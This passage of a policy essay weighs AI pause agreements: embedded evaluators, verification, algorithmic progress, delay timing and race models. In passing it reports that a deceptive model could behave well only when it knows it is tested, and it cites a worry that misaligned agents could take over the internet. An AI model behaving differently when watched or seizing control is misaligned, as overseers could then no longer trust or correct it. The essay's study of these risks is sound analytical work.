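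Evaluators embedded in a company can see more. Their access grew through three arrangements in 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a short trial at OpenAI, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the larger programme that followed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* covers the arrangement at Anthropic.

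| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff, for one escorted researcher from each group | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose independently |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed in November | Unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires | In Apollo's case, two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
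| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, for six researchers with company laptops and office space | Their own assessments. Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks them justified |

Two leading companies have embedded evaluators, and METR works at both. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Google, Meta and xAI have promised outside audits, but not embedded evaluators.

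These arrangements have an important gap as a check between rivals, because the evaluators are there to judge safety, not to tell competitors how fast the company is moving. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information, including details of model architecture. A competitor could learn that Anthropic had hidden a serious incident, but not necessarily that it had sped up its research. An agreement on pace would have to make evaluators responsible for telling competitors how fast a company is moving, and give them the right to raise an alarm quickly.

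An agreement would also need evaluators whom competitors trusted. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which is owned by Accenture, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

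Even an independent evaluator with full access can be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is very difficult to learn from tests how a model will behave in other settings. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a deceptive model could behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, so it argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. But companies want to protect the secrets this access would reveal more than any others.

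### Algorithmic research

Better algorithms let a party that cheats do more with a few hidden chips, and the research to develop them doesn't need a conspicuous building. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres, but would find it much harder to rule out a secret research programme. The researchers would still need chips for experiments, which gives inspectors some chance of detecting the programme. Being highly confident that no such programme existed anywhere would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than monitoring chips.

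Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would make research public, slow the improvement of algorithms and get most progress from additional chips, which a hidden programme can't easily copy. A commenter in a discussion of *AI 2040* argues for restricting research instead. Under this proposal, researchers would need security clearances, and spreading advanced knowledge would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times.

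Another commenter replies that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method, and each could use it without the other noticing. Secrecy might keep the method from everyone else, but it wouldn't stop either government from breaking the deal. Publishing research instead would help hidden programmes too. Neither secrecy nor publication would let a government check that its rival has stopped thinking about algorithms. Carlsmith suggests assuming that algorithms will keep improving and designing an agreement whose limits on computing power get stricter over time.

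### Who may see the secrets

An agreement that only forbids certain activities needs inspectors to find violations. An agreement that also lets developers take the next step once they show it is safe needs someone to judge their evidence, which may require learning how their best systems work.

Within one country, checking that AI systems are safe while protecting company secrets is manageable. Carlsmith imagines companies submitting a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to a government regulator that builds no AI of its own. The companies would keep competing without seeing each other's methods. Aviation regulators certify aircraft in much the same way. A government can also make it a crime for its officials to leak what they learn.

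The companies' private evaluators don't have that legal backing. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. Such a bar would protect secrets but make it harder for any one evaluator to compare how careful the companies were, whereas a national regulator could send officials to every company.

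An international body has no government above it to punish leaks, and its staff come from the competing countries. If it asked for American secrets to judge an American safety case, the US government would have good reason to suspect that the secrets would reach China. Carlsmith adds that leaked algorithms would help any hidden programmes, so each approval would shorten the time the agreement could safely last.

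Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. The centre would run tests on secret data and release only the results. This would work well for questions that software can answer, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. It would help less in judging a safety case, because experts may disagree about which tests matter and want to see the details.

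Rivals could avoid the difficulty by keeping no research secret. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that openness would let people learn which systems are dangerous and stop building them. But the country in front would lose most of its algorithmic lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspection can't settle this dispute over whether the United States keeps its lead.

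Plan A would leave each country to regulate its own companies while the others checked what they did. No world regulator would be needed, but China would still have to trust an American official's judgement that an American system was safe, or see the evidence itself. This problem is smaller if an agreement forbids further development instead of requiring officials to approve it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes close to this by banning superintelligence outright and allowing some less advanced work under supervision. The drawback is that even a developer with a good safety case could not build superintelligence.

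### Penalties and withdrawal

A penalty deters cheating only if it is likely enough and large enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gains 1 by racing. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 no longer deters cheating, because a side that cheats breaks even on average. If they catch a quarter, the penalty must be above 4. The penalty must also come before the cheating side becomes too powerful to punish.

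A government can fine companies, close data centres and prosecute executives at home, but against another country it would have to rely on measures such as trade sanctions or cutting off chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries that refused to join from building superintelligence, and only members could own or operate potentially dangerous chips. These rules would give outsiders a reason to join, but enforcing them against a powerful country might require force.

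The simplest punishment for a violation is to withdraw and resume racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's grim trigger, but doing so destroys the agreement. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

If an agreement collapses, the danger depends on what each side built while it lasted. *Additional research for Plan A* includes Tom Davidson's warning that the plan would accumulate "dry tinder", meaning large numbers of new chips that countries could quickly switch to forbidden research. In response, it considers a version that limits the supply of chips instead. That version would be easier to enforce and safer if it failed, but it would leave less computing power for beneficial uses while it lasted.

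### The threat of sabotage

Countries could also threaten to damage the data centres of a country that cheated. Carlsmith suggests that an agreement might put approved data centres where the other side could attack them if cooperation broke down. Each country would then have less to gain by expelling the inspectors.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on threats of sabotage and needs no treaty. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres.

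The threat can work only if states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal understates this difficulty. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed no new data centre, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Carlsmith worries about instability because a country might develop effective defences against sabotage. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack early.

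Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence needs maintenance. They want rivals to communicate, allow some verification, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would not endanger civilians. They also want states to develop effective means of sabotage, so that the threat stays believable.

These measures would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but some of them require the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Putting data centres in remote places would not help against a hidden cluster or a stolen algorithm. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a last resort to back up an inspected agreement than as a replacement for one. Even as a last resort it is dangerous, because the countries most able to carry it out also have nuclear weapons.

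### How long and how strict

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use controls on computing power to stop anyone from building and deploying potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and plans for more than a decade. The difference depends largely on how quickly better algorithms would make a small hidden cluster dangerous.

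The optimists have a good case for an agreement that caps large training runs for a few years, because inspectors could find most of the chips, and the proposed methods for checking what the chips are doing need engineering more than new science. But sceptics have good reason not to rely on a decades-long ban, which would eventually depend on policing ideas and small clusters all over the world. They can also fairly say that nobody has yet operated such a system between rival powers.

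A speed limit on using AI to improve AI would be less drastic than a halt to training, but harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know what each company used its models for. The United States could enforce such a limit on its own companies by embedding inspectors with legal powers in them. China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept the other's inspectors in that role.

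Even a cap on training would need a year or two of preparation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Neither country would have to agree to slow down first.

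## How much time each strategy buys

An agreement that takes a year or two to prepare is worthwhile only if it gains much more time than one company or country could gain alone. The simplest measure of that time is how much later the capability frontier reaches a given level than it would in an open race.

If a leader six months ahead stops, the frontier doesn't move until the nearest rival catches up, so every later capability level arrives at most about six months late. Slowing to half speed causes the same delay, because the rival then takes a year to catch up and the leader makes six months' progress in that time. A follower barely delays the frontier by stopping. Its absence may reduce the pressure on the leader and leave everyone with fewer ideas to copy. But if that slowed the leader by 5%, two years' progress would take only a little over a month longer.

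Racing for a lead can use up the time the lead was meant to provide. Suppose two companies are level, and one develops AI 25% faster for a year and then stops. It now has a three-month lead. When its rival catches up, the frontier is where it would have been if neither had sped up. The leader has had three months to study a stronger model, but that model also arrived three months early. If the rival had sped up too, neither would have gained a lead, and stronger models would have come sooner.

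A country can fall into the same trap if it always wants a larger lead, because it will never consider its lead large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

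### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research group, rates models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents less than a month of progress. Because Anthropic and OpenAI were tied, either could have stopped without delaying the public frontier.

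Public scores leave out unreleased models and are only a rough guide to time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that new models arrive at irregular intervals, so the gap depends on which releases one compares. Even so, a leading company could probably gain only weeks or a few months. OpenAI's training pause in the summer can't have delayed the frontier by much more than the two weeks it lasted, and it caused no delay if Anthropic was level with OpenAI.

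The United States has a larger lead to give up. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for unreleased American models. The gap between released models might also grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

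If America stopped, China might need longer than seven months to reach today's American frontier, because it would run out of newer models to copy. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A complete American stop might therefore delay the frontier by between seven and 13 months.

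The 13-month figure fits other evidence. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the effective compute used in the initial phase of training grows more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a 16-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about 14 months. The paper also reports that later phases of training add another threefold improvement a year, which would shorten the lead to about ten months.

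By the same arithmetic, a partial slowdown sets the leader back less than one might expect. Suppose American companies permanently gave up half their computing power but otherwise kept growing at the old rate. At tenfold growth a year, they would fall less than four months behind their old schedule and stay that far behind. Such a limit would be fairly safe for a country with a seven-month lead, but it would gain little time. To keep adding delay, a limit would have to slow the growth of computing power or the improvement of algorithms.

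Holding finished models back from the public doesn't slow the frontier either, but it could preserve a national lead. If American companies released every model six months later, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the real gap to stay about the same or widen. The effect depends on how much copying continues. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

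Neither a company acting alone nor an American lead of seven to nine months can provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even if China could copy nothing, the United States could delay for about 13 months, which would use up its whole lead. A two-year delay requires China's participation or some way to slow China down without its cooperation.

### How better algorithms wear down a pause

A pause that includes every leading developer can last longer than any one developer's lead. It can still fail if an outsider or a cheating participant learns to do more with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every *h* months, an outsider with 1/*k* of the leaders' computing power needs *h* × log₂*k* months to reach the level at which the leaders paused.

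The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, as cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53.

Many later estimates imply faster progress. Eli compiled several in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* and settled on a 6.3-fold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reached the same level with different amounts of computing power. The median improvement was about tenfold a year, though the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be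 60× per Year* looked only at models that reached a given level with less computing power than any earlier model.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Outsider with a tenth of the compute | Outsider with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| Eli | 6.3-fold | 15 months | 30 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
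| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The 27-month estimate is very uncertain, and anyone designing a pause would be unwise to count on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which would put the outsider with a tenth of the compute 15 to 40 months behind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers tenfold or more possible, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

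These rates also describe a period when the strongest models were improving, and a pause might lower them. Epoch AI suggests that most of the improvement may have come from better training data instead of new algorithms. If some of that data comes from stronger models, outsiders will get less of it once the strongest models stop improving. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of computing power to develop and test, so a cap on training runs would probably slow the development of new algorithms too.

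Small outsiders may gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages imply. Ho and colleagues' rate compounds to a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that models trained with about 10¹⁶ operations might have improved only 20-fold. This is reassuring about hobbyists but much less so about governments, because the largest training runs now exceed 10²⁶ operations. A secret project with a hundredth of that would still use about 100 million times as much compute as the small models in the paper.

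Automated research would instead shorten the time a pause buys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that improving algorithms is largely intellectual work, which AI may take over relatively early. At the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, the outsider with a tenth of the compute would need 27 months. It would need 53 months if a pause halved that rate, but only nine if automated research tripled it. A pause that lets everyone use existing models to search for better methods could therefore lose its effect several times faster than one that restricts this use.

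Better algorithms also let the pause's own participants keep advancing if they agree to limit only computing power. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times the effective compute of today's best, and the computing power behind the largest training runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports. If algorithms keep improving at the 2024 rate, developers in an open race would build the model in about 22 months. If they froze the size of training runs, they would take 53 months, a delay of more than two and a half years. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, the freeze would delay the model by less than ten months, from about 15 months to 24. If the agreement also halved that faster rate of improvement, developers would need 48 months, a delay of almost three years.

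A coordinated freeze on large training runs might gain several years, or only a little more time than an American slowdown could gain alone. The amount depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows well, and on how far the agreement restricts research.

### The overhang objection

During a freeze, companies could keep collecting chips and ideas they weren't allowed to use in large training runs. Critics of a pause call this stockpile an "overhang" and argue that releasing it all at once would be more dangerous than steady progress. At the rates above, with algorithms improving as in the 2024 estimate, the effective compute available for a single training run would grow about 160-fold during a two-year pause. Developers could then go straight to a model they would otherwise have reached after two years of smaller steps. Safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn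 from, and Carlsmith worries that the jump could harm a society that hadn't adapted to the accumulated progress.

The objection is that stronger models would arrive more suddenly after a pause, but they wouldn't arrive earlier. Even if developers instantly made up all the lost ground, they would only catch up to where they would have been without the pause, and the models due during those two years would still have come later. Developers probably wouldn't make up all of it, because companies that can't train stronger models have less reason to buy chips and less revenue to buy them with, and their researchers can't try out new ideas at full scale.

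An agreement can also end gradually. Under the repeated approvals that Carlsmith favours, a developer with a large stockpile would still have to move up one level at a time. Plan A takes a similar approach. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that the move to superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

These rules help only while somebody can enforce them. If the agreement collapses, each side has a reason to use its whole stockpile at once, before the other does. Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" warning concerns this case. So the overhang is a strong objection to a complete halt that might end suddenly, and a weaker one to pacing, which leaves less of the stockpile unused.

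The same effect reduces the time gained from a unilateral pause. A company that stops training for three months but keeps buying chips and running small experiments can resume with a larger run and regain some of the lost ground. It then loses less of its lead, but the world gains less than three months of extra time.

### What a delay is worth

Even a delay that works perfectly postpones whatever cures AI might bring. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

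Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

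If waiting makes the launch safer, however, Bostrom usually finds it best to wait, typically for less than ten years. The wait is short when safety work goes very quickly, because the danger soon becomes small, and when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

Each year of delay reduces the risk from AI but exposes people to another year of every other risk. Carlsmith puts this background risk at about 0.75% a year for individuals, roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year, and about 0.1% a year for civilisation as a whole. Assuming safe superintelligence would end these risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

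Suppose that chance is 20% today and that safety work cuts it by a fifth each year, to 16%, then 12.8%, and so on. The best delay depends on whose risk we count:

| Whose risk counts | Background risk per year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with 40 years left as Bostrom assumes | 2.5% | 3 years |
| People now alive, at Carlsmith's current death rate | 0.75% | 8 years |
| Civilisation, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 17 years |

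Bostrom's background risk is higher than Carlsmith's because an average of 40 remaining years accounts for people's rising chance of dying as they age. The danger from AI and the speed of safety work are the same in every row, so the gap between three years and 17 comes entirely from the background risk. People who agree about the technology can therefore want very different pauses if they assume different background risks.

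The first months of a delay are the most valuable. In this example, a seven-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.4 percentage points, while the background risk to people now alive over the same period is below 1.5%, even on Bostrom's figure. A leader could therefore have good reason to use up a short lead, provided it used the time well and the rival catching up was no more dangerous. A two-year delay would lower the chance from 20% to 12.8%. Amodei says that such a delay could "greatly reduce" the risk but gives no figure, and his claim depends on safety work going that fast. If the risk fell by only half a percentage point a year, waiting would be justified under Carlsmith's test for the sake of civilisation but not for the sake of people now alive.

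In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count future generations. In a reply to critics under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight and thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. But he criticises pause advocates who would wait until somebody proved that AI was safe. As the remaining danger shrinks, each further year of delay achieves less, while the background risk continues.

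When to pause matters as well as how long. "State risk" comes from being at a certain level of technology and builds up for as long as the world stays there, while "transition risk" comes from moving to the next level. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who draw this distinction, argue that faster progress can make long-run survival more likely by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. That argument is good for state risk but much weaker for transition risk, because the world has to take the dangerous step either way and hurrying leaves less time to prepare.

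If existing models gave terrorists a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophic pandemic, a two-year pause would add about two percentage points of risk. It would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of the next step by more than that. Carlsmith thinks the danger from biological weapons may well rise as AI spreads the necessary skills, and notes that this favours pausing earlier if one pauses at all. Shulman and Bostrom want to save the delay for the last stage before the most powerful systems, when researchers would have the best models to study. These arguments conflict most if models become dangerous well before they are advanced enough to show how superintelligence might go wrong. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If that is right, waiting for the last stage would mean living alongside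 such systems in the meantime.

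## How each strategy changes the work done on safety

Extra time makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety work, and competition affects how much of that work they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In other models, each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed.

### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

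A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

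Suppose there are five teams, *e* is 1, μ is 2, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all five choose a safety level of 0.4, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. A win is worth 0.4, so the team gains 0.002. But it might have won anyway, and its AI would then be slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/5, also 0.002. These cancel, so no team wants to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If there were only two teams, each would be more likely to win anyway, so it would bear more of the risk it added, and both would choose complete safety.

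The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the strongest team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When *e* is 0.5 and μ is 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2.1% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

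The model offers some support for dropping out. If one of five teams leaves in the first example, the other four raise their safety level from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. But the teams differ only in capability, not in conscientiousness, so the model leaves out the main worry of people who favour racing responsibly, which is that a careful team that leaves will hand the race to a careless one.

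Lower enmity makes every case in the table safer or leaves it equally safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Talk of a race that only one side can win presumably increases it.

### Knowing how close a rival is

In the table, the risk also rises as teams learn more about each other. When everyone knows who is ahead, the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity, *e*, is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so it gains nothing by overtaking. At maximum enmity, the leader can choose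 a safety level of only 0.3. If the two teams find that they are level, they give up almost all precautions.

This is a way of using up a lead to make time for safety work, and it is more effective when the lead is large and the rival doesn't much mind losing.

Even in this model, information can reduce the danger. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) argues that openness is often safer. It objects that Armstrong and colleagues let the smallest advantage decide the race. If luck also matters, cutting corners brings a less certain reward. Rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability then compete less, and this can outweigh the danger of other rivals learning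 that they are close. The paper finds that openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small advantages are very likely to decide the winner.

Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker competitors who have cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's safety work. This version seems more realistic for AI, since a company in second place could also lose control of a model.

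A firm can also rely on its rivals by letting them try a technology first and learning from what happens. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that the chance to learn from rivals can make firms wait, although a first-mover advantage can also make them deploy too early. They find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Waiting may protect one firm, but firms can't all rely on it, because one of them has to try the technology first.

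Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes pacing harder is compatible with the findings of Armstrong and colleagues. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. Publishing each company's progress could make a close race more frantic if nobody has agreed to slow down. Once companies have made conditional commitments, the same information lets them see whether the conditions hold. Inspectors who report on progress are therefore safer to introduce together with an agreement than before one.

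*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a more radical kind of openness, in which labs publish their methods as soon as they discover them. In the model, no lab can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

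In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better safety techniques make a race safer. If a given level of safety requires giving up less speed, each team still gives up the same amount of speed and gets more safety for it, until it is completely safe.

But a firm could use the improvement to go faster instead. Suppose its chance of disaster is *v*/*k*, where *v* is its speed and *k* measures how good its safety techniques are. If success is worth *v* and disaster is worth nothing, the firm's expected payoff is *v*(1 − *v*/*k*), which is highest when *v* is *k*/2. When *k* doubles, the firm goes twice as fast, and its chance of disaster stays at 50%.

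In this example, better techniques increase the risk if going 1% faster raises the value of success by a larger percentage the faster the firm already is. If success is worth *v* + *v*², for instance, doubling *k* from 1 to 2 raises the chance of disaster from 58% to 61%. This could happen in a race where slow firms have almost no hope of the main prize. If the percentage instead shrinks as the firm gets faster, better techniques reduce the risk.

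Help with safety can also backfire when there are too many competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk only if the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that value, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and extra resources increase the risk.

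Subsidies for safety work, or cheaper computing power for it, could backfire in a crowded race if firms can spend the savings on speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A public project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

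### How people and language models play

Theories of racing assume that players calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants online, asked each to act as a company, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more points in that round. Players got 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they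 were level.

The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied players each faced their own risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

Two players who always chose safe could expect about 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe and the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, they could expect only about 7 each. But choosing unsafe in just one of the nine rounds was enough to beat someone who always chose safe, and it carried only a 10% chance of a setback. Players therefore had good reason to take an occasional risk even at the highest maximum.

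The researchers found no significant difference in how careful people were when the maximum was 90% and when it was 60%, although they had predicted more care at 90%. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played either.

The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This resembles the models in which racing provokes racing. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one choice caused the next.

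The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe next fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when players' first choices were excluded. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, being ahead did not reduce the estimated odds. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one.

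*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made them 22% and 33% of the time. Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

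Changing the prompt's description of the player's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races among three to five copies of a model, adding players did not steadily increase unsafe play, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. The results are a reason not to let a language model choose a company's pace based on one prompt, but they reveal little about how companies behave.

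In both studies, an unsafe winner could ruin only itself, so neither can show how people would treat a risk that everyone shares. The game follows an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where the risk also falls only on the unsafe player. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model instead leaves every firm with nothing.

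A shared risk could make players more careful or less. Some people who gamble with their own winnings might refuse to gamble with somebody else's. But a careful player in the experiment was safe from the opponent's recklessness. If a disaster would ruin both players, caution would protect them less, and a player who expected a reckless opponent might see little point in it. To find out, researchers would need to run a version in which one player's setback also wipes out the other's points.

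### Whether the threat of a pause produces safety work

A company's own rules can affect how much safety work it does. Under Anthropic's original policy, the company might have had to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Holden Karnofsky describes how this possibility affected two sets of safeguards.

Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy required strong protection. The policy also made departments with other priorities cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the working product and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with false alarms and customers who wanted exemptions.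 Karnofsky is unsure whether this was worth the effort, but thinks it showed that a policy can get a company to do safety work it would otherwise have neglected.

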